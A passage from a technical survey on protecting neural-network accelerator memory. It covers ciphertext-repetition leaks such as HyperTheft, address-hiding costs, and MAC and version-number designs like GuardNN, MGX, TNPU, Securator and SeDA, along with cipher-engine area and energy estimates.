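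Two other leaks can be inferred from how language models use memory. The KV cache grows by a fixed amount per token, so an attacker could tell how long a conversation is from the cache's traffic. A model that activates only some of its parts for each token also reads different weights for different text, so an attacker who sees which weights it reads could probably learn something about the subject.

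### When the same ciphertext comes back

Deterministic encryption also leaks information through repeated ciphertexts, which let the attackers in TEE.fail recover signing keys. *CipherGuard* (2025) notes that this problem affects any TEE with deterministic encryption if the attacker can read the ciphertext, through software or on the bus.

Judging from the cipher, encrypted weights should reveal very little. The processor writes them to DRAM once, and every later read returns the same ciphertext, so the attacker learns nothing new by watching longer. Comparing the ciphertext at different addresses does not help either, because the same data encrypts differently at each address. There are two exceptions. If the operating system filled the memory with zeros before the weights arrived, any block whose ciphertext stayed the same must consist of zeros, which reveals where some of the zeros are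 in a network with many zero weights. If the owner later loads an updated model at the same addresses under the same key, the attacker can see which blocks changed.

Activations are more exposed than weights because the processor keeps writing new ones to the same addresses. Suppose a network stores them as 32-bit numbers, four to a block, and replaces negative results with zero. If half the activations are zero, independently, one write in 16 stores a block of zeros. Over 1,000 inputs, the same ciphertext appears at that address about 62 times, while other ciphertexts almost never repeat. The attacker can therefore identify the ciphertext of zeros without the key, and then see whenever all four results are zero. With 8-bit activations, a block holds 16 numbers, and under the same assumption only one write in 65,536 would be all zeros. Zeros tend to cluster in real networks, so the actual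 rate is probably higher.

Most language models use activation functions that rarely produce an exact zero, so they should leak less this way. Their KV caches could still reveal when two conversations start with the same text, if the server stores the caches one after the other at the same addresses and the arithmetic gives identical results.

### HyperTheft

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such repetitions in *HyperTheft* to steal the function of networks protected by AMD's SEV. Their attacker controls the host but cannot decrypt anything, and knows only what type of input the network accepts and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They found that the repetitions came mostly from functions that turn many different values into few, such as the one that turns negative results into zero. The weights, which had been loaded beforehand, caused none.

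The attack has three steps:

1. While the victim network processes one input, the attacker records a 1 for each write that leaves the ciphertext at its address unchanged, and a 0 for each write that changes it.
2. A second network compresses this long string of bits into 64 numbers.
3. From those numbers, it generates weights for a substitute network, which the attacker can then run.

The attacker trains the second network in advance on their own networks, which solve related tasks. For example, they take eight types of images, build 28 networks that each distinguish two of the types, and record a trace of each network. The second network learns to turn a trace into weights that solve the same task as the traced network. In the tests, the victim networks classified types of images that the attacker had never used.

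Most of the generated substitutes reached 77% to 97% accuracy. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they scored 77% to 88%, compared with 90% to 95% for the victims and 50% for random guessing. A small substitute for a ResNet with ten classes reached only 68% to 73%. When the attacker generated 21 substitutes from a single trace for each class and combined their predictions by voting, accuracy rose to between 91% and 94%.

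"Recovering the weights" overstates the result, because the generated weights differ from the victim's and only behave similarly. The trace also depends on the picture the victim was processing, so some of the success may come from information about that picture. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later used the same kind of leak to steal the inputs themselves. However, the generated weights did carry some information specific to the victim. With them, an attacker could correctly tell whether a picture had been in the victim's training data in 57% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% to 81% with the victim's real weights.

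Yuan and colleagues tested small networks, mostly image classifiers. For most of the networks, they simulated the recording tool because it did not yet support the current SEV-SNP firmware. For a vision transformer, a larger type of network, they replaced only the attention layers and left the other weights public. These tests do not show that the method could copy a large language model, and 64 numbers seem far too few to describe one.

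The group suggests adding tiny random noise to activations before writing them to memory, which would make repeats rare, but did not test this. Counter mode would remove the leak altogether. Memory addresses would remain visible with either remedy.

### What it costs to hide the addresses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is the general defence against address leaks. It makes extra reads and writes and keeps moving data around, so an observer learns only how many operations took place. The overhead is high because each real access requires many others, and Liu and colleagues point out that the number of extra accesses must grow with the logarithm of the memory size. Hu and colleagues put the extra memory traffic at up to ten times, which they consider impractical for GPUs. *OTRO* proposes ORAM only for the tokenizer, which handles far less data than the layers, and reports that simple oblivious versions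 were too slow for a live service.

Liu and colleagues hide only the boundaries between layers. Shortly before each boundary, the processor shuffles between 64 and 512 addresses without revealing their new order, and adds dummy reads and writes among them. Their method also scatters all the network's data across memory when the program is built. The attacker then cannot tell exactly where one layer ends and the next begins.

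In simulations on the four small networks, this increased memory accesses by an average of 4.5% with 64 shuffled addresses and 39% with 512. The number of structures an attacker would have to consider grew by many orders of magnitude. The extra traffic was lowest for the networks with the largest layers, because the shuffled region was small compared with each layer. But the region's small relative size also weakens the protection, because an attacker who knows a layer's size to within a few hundred numbers out of tens of millions can still recognise a common design. Che and Wang also object that shuffling cannot hide the fact that each layer reads what the previous one wrote.

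The DNNCloak design disguises layers in three ways. It splits each layer into up to 32 parts on average and makes each part read the previous part's output unnecessarily, which creates false layer boundaries. It keeps a random share of the activations in a 32-kilobyte on-chip buffer, so they look smaller in the memory traffic than they are. It also adds dummy memory accesses to pooling layers, which merge neighbouring results. These layers would otherwise stand out because they use memory only about a third as intensively as convolutional layers.

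In a simulation of four image networks on DDR4 memory, these measures increased the time spent on memory by an average of 26%. The number of possible structures for AlexNet rose from 24 to about 13 trillion. A further step reorders the weights, encrypts only the record of their order and removes the smallest 40% of them. With this step, memory time fell to 86% of the unprotected networks'. That comparison favors the design, since removing 40% of the weights from an unprotected network would also reduce its memory traffic.

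### How much the structure is worth

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how useful the structure is to an attacker. Many companies build on published architectures and keep only their trained weights secret. An attacker can then compare the trace with a short list of well-known designs instead of most of the 13 trillion candidates, and learns at most which design the owner picked. In HyperTheft, knowing the victim's exact structure made almost no difference on two-class tasks. On the ten-class task it raised accuracy from 68–73% to 77–83%, but a deeper generic substitute did about as well.

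DeepSniffer's results suggest that structure matters more to an attacker who wants to fool a network, although using substitutes from the right family already doubled or tripled the success rate. For a large language model, structure alone is of limited use to a thief, because the 2018 attack ends by training the candidates, which takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a leading model. A trace would still show how many layers the model has and how large they are, which could be valuable to a competitor if the developer keeps the model's size and design secret.

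When a model's architecture is published, protecting the user's text from address leaks is a higher priority than protecting the layers. The tokenizer is the natural place to start, because its memory accesses can reveal a prompt word for word.

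## Why does protecting memory slow neural networks down, and how do accelerator designs avoid it?

Few designs hide addresses, because the dummy traffic takes up room on the memory bus. Ordinary protection also takes up room on the bus, though less of it, and every MAC and version number that the memory controller fetches from DRAM delays some weights or activations. The delay matters most on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, because accelerators often spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

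### Waiting for data

To test MGX, their design for protecting accelerator memory, Hua and colleagues simulated an accelerator that resembles Google's first TPU. It has about 65,000 multipliers running at 700 MHz, enough for 46 trillion multiplications per second. Its memory bandwidth, the most data its DRAM can deliver per second, is 76.8 GB across four channels of DDR4. To keep all its multipliers busy, the chip has to use each byte it fetches in about 600 multiplications.

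Convolutional layers can manage this because each filter slides across a whole map. On a 32 × 32 map, one weight is used in about 1,000 multiplications. A language model uses each weight only once per token in each conversation. An accelerator with this memory running the 70 GB model from the earlier examples for one user would need 0.91 seconds per token just to read the weights, and its multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce the problem by processing many conversations together, so each weight read is used for all of them, and by using chips with HBM.

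When memory is the bottleneck, 10% more traffic means about 10% more time, but it may add no time when arithmetic is the bottleneck. In simulations for the first version of MGX, from 2020, Hua and colleagues ran AlexNet without protection on a small accelerator with different numbers of memory channels. It took 33.7 milliseconds with one channel, 16.5 with two and 14.2 with four. Going from one channel to two halved the time because the multipliers had been idle for lack of data. Going from two to four saved only 14% because by then arithmetic took most of the time.

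### What the metadata adds

An 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte line adds 12.5% to the traffic, and an 8-byte version number adds the same again. That makes 25% before the controller reads any part of an integrity tree. A single MAC can also cover a longer stretch of data, which reduces the extra traffic in proportion. For the 70 GB model, with one conversation and 76.8 GB per second, the figures are:

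| Metadata in DRAM | Extra traffic | Extra data per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.91 s |
| MAC and version number per 64 bytes | 25% | 17.5 GB | 1.14 s |
| MAC per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 8.75 GB | 1.03 s |
| MAC per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 1.1 GB | 0.93 s |
| MAC per 1,024 bytes | 0.8% | 0.55 GB | 0.92 s |

An on-chip metadata cache cannot do much better than this. Once the accelerator has checked the eight lines of data that a line of MACs covers, it doesn't need those MACs again until its next pass over the weights, and by then other metadata has replaced them in the cache.

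Researchers have simulated accelerators that adopt a processor's scheme unchanged. For MGX, Hua and colleagues used a copy of the first SGX engine with a 32-kilobyte metadata cache. Averaged over inference (answering queries) and training, networks took 1.24 times as long as without protection on the large accelerator and 1.32 times as long on a smaller one for phones. In *GuardNN*, an accelerator design by the same group, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) measured 1.25 times for inference and 1.29 times for training with the same kind of protection. Training slows down more because it moves more data and pushes metadata out of the cache more often.

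In *TNPU*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the accelerators built into phone and car processors, which share DRAM with the CPU. They ran 14 networks on two simulated accelerators, and a processor-style tree increased running time by 21.1% on the small one and 17.3% on the large one. The largest increase, 63.2%, was for a network that analyses sentiment in text. It reads small, scattered pieces of data, so it uses only a little of each metadata line it fetches.

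The depth of the tree has little effect on running time. In the 2020 simulations, Hua and colleagues extended the protected memory from 128 MB to 8 GB, which added two levels to the tree, and the running time changed by less than 0.2%. A network that reads memory in order rarely needs the upper levels, and when it does, they are already in the cache. Most of the slowdown comes from fetching the version numbers and MACs at the bottom, so an accelerator has to avoid those fetches.

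### Computing version numbers instead of storing them

A processor stores version numbers because it cannot predict how often a program will write to each address. An accelerator's writes are much more predictable because, before a network runs, a compiler translates it into a fixed schedule of which layer writes to which addresses and in what order. GuardNN and MGX compute each version number from the accelerator's position in this schedule.

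The 2020 version of MGX sets two rules for these numbers. Every write must use a number never used before at that address, and every read must use the number from the latest write to the address. Reads can otherwise happen in any order. Thousands of lines can share a number because the pad and the MAC also depend on the address.

Because the accelerator doesn't store version numbers in DRAM, an attacker can't roll them back. Replayed data therefore fails its MAC check, and the accelerator doesn't need an integrity tree. The same check would detect a write dropped by an interposer like DDRop's. Counter-mode encryption also helps the accelerator resist dictionary attacks like TEE.fail.

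During inference, a single constant is enough for all of the model's weights, as in Naskar's Tessera. A counter on the chip goes up by one when the owner loads new weights. If an attacker then puts back part of the old model, the MAC check fails.

**Activations.** If each layer writes its activations once per input, the version number can combine the number of inputs so far with the layer number. While processing input 5, layer 3 writes with the number (5, 3), and layer 4 uses the same number to read the data. For input 6, layer 3 writes to the same addresses with (6, 3). Hua and colleagues calculate that a 64-bit number would take about 280,000 years to run out on an accelerator that runs 1,000 inputs per second through a 1,000-layer network.

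Layers often write more than once, because their data does not fit on the chip. The accelerator then splits the matrices into tiles, works on a few at a time and stores partial results in DRAM. In an example from MGX, the accelerator multiplies a matrix A, in two tiles, by a matrix B, in four, to get a result C in two tiles. If n is the last version number in use, the steps are:

| Step | Calculation | Reads partial result with | Writes result with |
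|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 = A1 × B1 | – | n + 1 |
| 2 | C2 = A1 × B2 | – | n + 1 |
| 3 | C1 = C1 + A2 × B3 | n + 1 | n + 2 |
| 4 | C2 = C2 + A2 × B4 | n + 1 | n + 2 |

C1 and C2 can share a number because they have different addresses. The program on the accelerator's control processor stores the current number for each layer, which takes 1 kilobyte for a 127-layer network.

In training, the accelerator runs an input forward through the network and saves all the activations, then works backward to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight. Each round of training updates every weight exactly once, so the number of updates serves as the weights' version number. The backward pass only reads the saved activations, so their version numbers stay the same. GuardNN gives gradients the version numbers of the corresponding activations, which is safe only if gradients and activations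 never use the same address in the same round. MGX avoids this problem by keeping separate counts for gradients and using two bits of each version number to mark whether it belongs to weights, activations or gradients.

The GuardNN and MGX papers cover all the cases above but not the KV cache. The closest case they cover is recurrent networks, an older type that processes text step by step. The 2020 version of MGX treats each step as another layer. The same rules can extend to a KV cache, though this is untested here. In the earlier example, each token adds two lists of 2,048 bytes per layer. Each list fills 32 whole lines, which the accelerator writes once and then only reads. The version number could therefore be a counter that goes up whenever the server assigns that part of memory to a new conversation. If the server assigns memory in blocks of 16 tokens, the twenty conversations from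 the earlier example fill 12,500 blocks, and an 8-byte counter for each block would take 100 kilobytes on the chip. The replay attack on another customer's conversation would then fail, because the counter would have increased since the old data was written.

Some servers make this harder by guessing several tokens ahead with a small model and discarding the wrong guesses. The accelerator then overwrites the discarded entries with new ones in the same conversation. If the version number were only the block's counter, the accelerator would reuse a pad. The chip would also have to count the discards and store which tokens each count applies to.

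### How GuardNN and MGX performed

GuardNN has the stronger evidence for encryption alone because it was tested on a working prototype. The prototype added AES engines and a version-number generator to CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, and ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. It classified images with AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, using 128 to 1,024 of the chip's arithmetic blocks and 6- or 8-bit weights. Encryption reduced the speed by 0.2% to 3.1%, mainly because three AES engines could not always keep up with the memory. A fourth engine reduced the worst case to 1.9%. Preparing the chip took 23 milliseconds for the key exchange, plus 2 to 43 milliseconds to load a network's weights.

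GuardNN and MGX both rely on simulation for encryption and MACs. MGX uses one 8-byte MAC for every 512 bytes of data, the amount its example accelerator reads at a time.

| Design | Test | Networks | Slowdown, inference | Slowdown, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, 2020 version | Simulated small accelerator | Four image classifiers | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| MGX, 2022 version | Two simulated accelerators | Four image classifiers, a language model (BERT), a recommender (DLRM; inference only) | 3.2% | 4.7% |
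| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA prototype | Four image classifiers | 0.2–3.1% | Not tested |
| GuardNN, encryption and MACs | Simulated large accelerator | Nine, including BERT and speech recognition | About 5% | About 7% |

The text of GuardNN gives its simulated slowdowns as 1.05% and 1.07%. These are almost certainly factors of 1.05 and 1.07, or slowdowns of 5% and 7%, because the paper's comparison with other methods lists a factor of 1.05 for VGG and describes it as 5%.

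The lower figures in the 2020 version of MGX come partly from easier conditions. That version used one MAC per 1,024 bytes and tested no language model or recommender. CHaiDNN cannot train networks, so Hua and colleagues estimated the backward pass from an ordinary forward pass. The 2022 simulation models the backward pass more fully, but neither version includes weight updates.

Hua and colleagues also tested the two parts of MGX separately. Inference took 1.08 times as long as without protection when they computed version numbers but kept one MAC for every 64 bytes, and 1.16 times as long when they used one MAC for every 512 bytes but stored the version numbers and a tree. Computing the version numbers gives the larger gain because it also removes the tree.

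Both designs create a new risk, because the encryption is secure only if the accelerator computes the numbers correctly. A compiler error that repeated a number would expose data without causing a visible fault. MGX includes the program that generates the numbers in the attestation, so a customer can check which program is running, though not that it is free of errors. GuardNN keeps the write counters in hardware and lets the untrusted host CPU supply only the numbers for reads, where a wrong number makes the data decrypt to noise but reveals nothing. When a customer also wants integrity, the accelerator signs a record of every instruction it received, which the customer can compare with the expected sequence.

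### TNPU

In TNPU, the software that controls the accelerator runs in a protected area of the CPU and keeps a table of version numbers. The table has one number for each tensor (an array of values such as one layer's activations), or one for each tile while the accelerator is still working on the tensor. Every command to move data in or out of the accelerator carries the right version number, and the accelerator includes it in the MACs. The table is small, 1.3 kilobytes on average and 7.5 at most, so the CPU can protect it with an ordinary integrity tree over 128 MB of memory.

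In simulation, networks ran 10.0% faster with TNPU on the small accelerator and 7.5% faster on the large one than with a tree over all of memory. When three accelerators shared one metadata cache, they ran 13.3% and 8.7% faster. With one accelerator, the full tree slowed networks by 21.1% and 17.3%, so TNPU still slows them by about 9% or 10%. Much of this slowdown is probably due to TNPU's MACs, which cover only 64 bytes each and therefore add 12.5% to the traffic.

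TNPU encrypts the accelerator's data with AES-XTS and uses version numbers only in the MACs, so it detects replays but remains vulnerable to dictionary attacks on the bus. Its dependence on the CPU may also add overhead for language models, which need a new round of commands for every token. Results from the 14 networks that Lee and colleagues tested do not show how large that overhead would be.

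### One check for a whole layer

MGX still stores MACs in DRAM. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) proposed a design, later renamed Securator, that stores none. A layer's results are normally used only as input to the layers that follow, so the accelerator can check them all together once the next layer has read them.

Securator computes a 32-byte MAC for every 64-byte block it writes or reads, but keeps only running totals, which it updates by XOR. One register collects the MACs of all writes in a layer, another the MACs of partial results that the layer reads back, and a third the MACs of finished results when the next layer reads them for the first time. Suppose a layer writes a block twice, once as a partial result with MAC M1 and once in its final form with MAC M2:

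| Event | Writes | Reads in the same layer | First reads in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the partial result | M1 | 0 | 0 |
| Read it back | M1 | M1 | 0 |
| Write the final result | M1 XOR M2 | M1 | 0 |
| Next layer reads it | M1 XOR M2 | M1 | M2 |

At the end, the first total must equal the XOR of the other two. If someone has changed or replayed a block, the two values almost certainly differ. By then the accelerator may have already calculated with altered data, so the chip must hold back its output until the check passes.

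Securator also generates version numbers more simply than earlier designs. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the numbers in convolutions and matrix multiplications follow a simple pattern. If a layer updates three output tiles for each of two input channels, the writes carry the numbers 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and the sequence repeats for the next part of the image. For each layer, the CPU sends how many times each number repeats, how high the numbers go and how many times the sequence recurs, and a small circuit generates the version numbers from these three values.

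In their simulation of five image classifiers, Securator ran 16% faster than its closest competitor, TNPU. They tested only inference.

Xuan and colleagues object that real networks don't divide their layers so neatly. When a filter slides across a tile's edge, it needs values from the neighbouring tile, so the accelerator reads those values more than once and recomputes their MACs each time. Consecutive layers also often use tiles of different shapes, so the next layer's tiles cut across the blocks that the previous layer wrote. Xuan and colleagues argue that the totals may then fail to match even though nobody has tampered with the data. A false alarm is serious because Securator restarts the system when it finds a mismatch.

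How damaging this is depends on a circuit that the Securator paper omits for lack of space. Securator lets the next layer read in any order as long as it reads everything, and Shrivastava and Sarangi say a simple circuit can recognise the first read of each tile. If that circuit works for overlapping tiles, the overlaps add work but don't cause errors. Xuan and colleagues did not test their criticism by simulating Securator. They also warn that an attacker could swap two tiles unnoticed, because XOR gives the same result in any order, but this applies to a simpler scheme, not to Securator, which includes each block's position in its MAC. The design by Xuan and colleagues chooses block sizes that fit the tiles of both layers.

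MACs that each cover 512 bytes cause a milder form of the same problem. If a tile ends in the middle of a 512-byte block, the accelerator has to fetch the whole block to check it.

### Irregular reads and mixtures of experts

The rules for version numbers apply only to writes, so reads that depend on the input cause no problems. Skipping a write only leaves a version number unused. Hua and colleagues confirmed that the scheme works for networks that skip some calculations depending on the picture. With one such method, the number of activations that ResNet-50 read and wrote varied between 1.9 and 2.2 million per picture, and the computed version numbers still worked.

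MACs are more sensitive to irregular reads. DLRM, the recommender in the MGX tests, looks up short rows in very large tables, and which rows it reads depends on the user. To check a single 64-byte row with its own MAC, the accelerator reads 128 bytes, because DRAM delivers the MAC as part of a 64-byte line. With one MAC per 512 bytes, it would have to read 576 bytes. MGX therefore keeps one MAC per 64 bytes for these tables. A genome-comparison accelerator, which reads from practically random addresses, also needed one MAC per 64 bytes. MGX slowed it by 4% on average, compared with 14% for the processor-style scheme, although this accelerator depends less on memory speed than most.

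Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. The published tests do not include such a model, but the rules above suggest how it would behave. The experts' weights never change during inference, so a constant version number is enough whichever experts a token uses. Each expert is a long run of consecutive weights, typically megabytes, so 512-byte MACs remain efficient. Securator's totals would need changes because they assume that the accelerator reads the whole layer, and Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude networks that skip calculations depending on the data. Keeping one total per expert might solve the problem.

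### From simulator to chip

The simulations are stronger evidence for the central idea than for any particular slowdown, because the results depend heavily on the assumptions. GuardNN was about 5% slower than an unprotected accelerator in its own simulation, but 44% slower when Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated it. They gave it one MAC per 64 bytes and no MAC cache, so every data access required another access for the MAC. They consider it impractical for each MAC to cover a larger block, because each layer of a modern network reads its input in a different order. In the same tests, TNPU was 22% slower than an unprotected accelerator, about twice the slowdown implied by its own paper.

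Xuan and colleagues, by contrast, measured slowdowns close to the original figures for MGX. With one MAC per 512-byte block, the slowdown was 4.28% on a server accelerator and 2.90% on a phone accelerator, and with one per 64-byte block it was about 11% on both. MAC block size therefore explains much of the disagreement, and whether large blocks are practical depends on how well a compiler can align the tiles with them.

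The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups share tools. The GuardNN, MGX and TNPU papers and Xuan and colleagues' study all use versions of SCALE-Sim, an open-source accelerator simulator from the chip designer Arm, and Shrivastava and Sarangi checked their own simulator against it. Cipher engines have to keep up with memory, and the simulated chips use DDR that delivers tens of gigabytes per second, whereas the HBM on a large GPU delivers thousands. The tests also leave out much of what a busy server does, such as handling many conversations of different lengths at once.

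For a large language model, the amount of extra memory traffic may predict the slowdown better than simulations of image classifiers do. Such a model often uses all the bandwidth its memory can provide, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the traffic. With computed version numbers and one MAC for every 512 bytes, the slowdown would be about 2%, provided that the cipher engines are fast enough and the compiler keeps the tiles aligned. With one MAC for every 64 bytes, it would be at least 12.5%.

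## How much chip area and energy do the cipher engines take?

An accelerator can avoid most of the extra memory traffic, but it still has to encrypt or decrypt every byte that crosses the memory bus. It therefore needs enough cipher engines to match the memory's full bandwidth, or the engines will limit the whole chip's speed.

### Counting the engines

A pipelined AES engine has separate circuits for the ten rounds of 128-bit AES, so it can start a new 16-byte block in every clock cycle while earlier blocks are still in progress. At 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second, it handles 16 GB per second. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by this figure gives the number of engines:

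| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Engines at 1 GHz | Engines at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 204.8 GB/s | 13 | 7 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 18 | 9 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 1,200 | 600 |
| AMD MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | 1,457 | 729 |

The two Jetson figures come from NVIDIA's specifications. For Rubin, its current data-centre GPU, NVIDIA lists 19.2 TB per second of HBM4 bandwidth. It had originally announced 22 TB per second, which would take 1,375 engines, but lowered the figure in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). The AMD figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

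A higher clock rate reduces the number of engines needed but not the total work, because every block still goes through ten rounds. It may also raise the energy per byte if the circuits need a higher voltage to run faster.

These counts are for counter mode. AES-XTS needs a fifth AES operation to compute the tweak for each 64-byte line, so it takes about a quarter more engines. A 256-bit key leaves the count unchanged but makes each pipelined engine about 40% larger, because AES then runs 14 rounds instead of 10.

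### From engines to chip area

Lee, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *SecureLoop*, a tool for planning encrypted accelerators, compare three ways to build an AES engine. Besides the pipelined design, there is a "parallel" one that takes 11 cycles per block and a tiny "serial" one that takes 336. The table adds what each would need to keep up with a Jetson AGX Orin at 1 GHz:

| AES design | Gates per engine | Engines needed | Total gates | Energy per byte |
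|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 78,800 | 13 | 1.0 million | 10.3 pJ |
| Parallel | 9,200 | 141 | 1.3 million | 12.2 pJ |
| Serial | 3,000 | 4,301 | 12.9 million | 48 pJ |

The pipelined engine is the largest, but it needs the least area for a given speed. Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel design as a compromise between speed and area. That choice makes sense for a chip with very slow memory, but it takes eleven parallel engines, or 101,200 gates, to match the speed of one pipelined engine.

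Cipher engines take up little of a large GPU's area. Counting each gate as four transistors, the standard unit, Rubin's 1,200 pipelined engines would take about 380 million transistors. The GPU has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), so the engines would add 0.11% to the transistor count, or 0.2% if each also had a circuit for computing MACs. Their share of the chip's area is probably higher than their share of its transistors, because on-chip memory packs transistors more tightly than a cipher engine does.

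On a small accelerator, the same engines can take up a large part of the chip. Lee and colleagues consider adding a pipelined engine and a MAC circuit for each of weights, inputs and outputs to Eyeriss, a low-power research accelerator. The three pairs total 416,700 gates, about 35% of Eyeriss's logic.

Hua and colleagues give a much lower estimate for GuardNN, based on Google's first TPU. They use a published AES engine built in a 28-nanometre (nm) process, which occupies 0.0031 square millimetres, draws 3.85 milliwatts and encrypts 991 megabits per second at 875 MHz. The TPU, also a 28 nm chip, runs at 700 MHz and reads at most 34 GB per second. At that clock rate it needs 344 engines, which add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. This is just enough to encrypt each byte once, so MACs that also use AES would need more.

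The percentages are low mainly because the TPU has so little memory bandwidth. Rubin has 565 times as much, and matching it would take about 155,000 of the same 28 nm engines, which would occupy 480 square millimetres and draw about 600 watts. The overhead was also much higher on GuardNN's FPGA prototype. One AES engine added 8.2% to the logic cells of the version with 512 arithmetic blocks, and the prototype needed three because the FPGA ran at only 200 MHz.

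### Energy per byte

The pipelined engine in SecureLoop's comparison uses 165.1 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per block, or 10.3 pJ per byte. The MAC circuit raises this to 13.9 pJ per byte. SecureLoop models its accelerators in a 40/45 nm process but does not name the process behind these energy figures. GuardNN's 28 nm engine uses about 31 pJ per byte, three times as much as the pipelined one. It is designed to be very small and takes 113 cycles to process each block.

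Moving a byte to or from DRAM takes more energy than encrypting it. Common rules of thumb for the transfer are about 4 pJ per bit (32 pJ per byte) for HBM2, an earlier generation of HBM, and 8 pJ per bit (64 pJ per byte) for LPDDR4, the low-power memory in phones. At those rates, pipelined AES would account for 24% of the combined transfer and encryption energy with HBM2 and 14% with LPDDR4. With MACs included, the shares would be 30% and 18%.

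These shares are probably too high for current chips, because smaller transistors reduce the energy of a cipher engine much more than the energy needed to drive DRAM cells and the wires between chips. At 10.3 pJ per byte, encrypting Rubin's full memory traffic would draw about 200 watts. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per GPU including its share of the other equipment, so encryption would use 8% of the power. If an engine on Rubin's 3 nm process used a fifth of the energy, which is only a guess, encryption would draw 40 watts, or 1.6%. Power measurements of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in secure mode don't include this energy, because those GPUs leave their HBM unencrypted.

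The whole Jetson AGX Orin module has a power budget of 15 to 60 watts. At the same 10.3 pJ per byte, encryption at full memory speed would draw 2.1 watts. That draw matters in a battery-powered robot, although the module's memory rarely runs at full speed continuously.

### Scheduling around slow engines

A designer who cannot include enough engines can reschedule the accelerator's work so that less data passes through them. SecureLoop searches for such a schedule in three steps. It first finds the best schedules for each layer, taking the chip's bandwidth to be that of the memory or the engines, whichever is lower. It then chooses the shape and size of the data blocks that each MAC covers. Finally, it tries thousands of combinations of each layer's six best schedules, because a schedule that suits one layer may split the data awkwardly for the next.

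Lee and colleagues simulated an accelerator like Eyeriss with 168 arithmetic units, memory that delivers 64 bytes per cycle and three parallel engines that together handle about 4.4. Before they added encryption, arithmetic had limited the speed of all three test networks. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the time without protection:

| Network | Each MAC covers one tile | Full SecureLoop schedule |
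|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (first five layers) | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 | 9.86 |

Scheduling helped MobileNetV2 the most, cutting its running time by a third, but the network still ran almost ten times slower than without protection because no schedule can make up for engines that are far too slow. Doubling the memory bandwidth did not speed up AlexNet, and adding arithmetic units barely helped a chip with one parallel engine. The best designs for their area often had a smaller on-chip buffer and used the saved space for a pipelined engine.

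### MACs at several levels

When consecutive layers use different tiles, an accelerator may have to fetch data it doesn't need just to check a MAC. In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use SecureLoop's search to choose blocks that fit both layers. Their 2026 design replaces the search with a short calculation. The block length in each dimension is the greatest common divisor of the length the two tiles share and the lengths left over.

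Suppose one layer writes a tile 30 numbers wide and 30 high, and the next layer reads a part of it that is 20 wide and 30 high. This leaves a width of 10 unread, and the largest width that divides both 20 and 10 is 10, so blocks should be 10 wide and 30 high, covering 300 numbers each. The next layer then reads exactly two blocks. SecureLoop's exhaustive search found the same block size. The calculation works less well when the two widths have no large common divisor. If the second tile were 19 wide, the blocks would shrink to a width of one, and the chip would have to compute ten times as many MACs.

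Both designs combine these MACs into larger ones:

- **Block MAC:** covers one block, and depends on its address, version number, layer and position.
- **Tile MAC:** covers a tile, in the 2026 version only.
- **Layer MAC:** the XOR of all the block MACs in a layer, small enough to keep on the chip.
- **Model MAC:** a single value for all the weights.

The larger the level, the later the check, and the chip can verify a model MAC only at the end of inference.

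The two papers report the same speed results for 13 simulated networks. SeDA added 0.12% to memory traffic on a server accelerator and 0.03% on a phone accelerator, and slowed the networks by less than 1%. The main reported gain of about 12% is relative to MGX with one MAC per 64 bytes. Compared with MGX at one MAC per 512 bytes, the setting MGX's designers chose, the gain works out to about 4.5% on the server chip and 3% on the phone chip.

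The 2026 paper also claims an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. This is the reduction in the energy that protection adds, from 12.9% to 1.6%, so the memory's total energy use fell by about 10%. The measurement covers only DRAM accesses, not the cipher engines.

### Several pads from one AES result

SeDA is also designed to avoid adding engines. Standard counter mode runs AES four times for each 64-byte line. Running it once and using the same pad for all four blocks would expose the whole line if any block is zero.

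SeDA therefore gives each block a different pad without running AES again. AES starts by expanding its key into a series of round keys, one for each round. SeDA computes a single AES result, S, from the line's address and version number, and XORs it with a different round key for each block:

`pad 1 = S XOR K1`, `pad 2 = S XOR K2`, and so on

The 2026 version instead XORs S with combinations of round keys, which gives 1,024 possible pads with a 128-bit key and 16,384 with a 256-bit key. In a 28 nm model, the area and power of conventional engines grew in proportion to bandwidth, while the new design's stayed almost constant because each additional pad takes only some XOR gates.

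This is much weaker than standard counter mode. XORing the first two pads of a line gives:

`(S XOR K1) XOR (S XOR K2) = K1 XOR K2`

XORing the two pads cancels S, the only part that depends on the address and the version number, so the result is the same for every line and every write until the key changes. An attacker who knows that one line contains only zeros can XOR its first two ciphertext blocks to get K1 XOR K2. XORing this value with the first two ciphertext blocks of any other line gives the XOR of that line's first two data blocks, which exposes either block wherever the other is zero.

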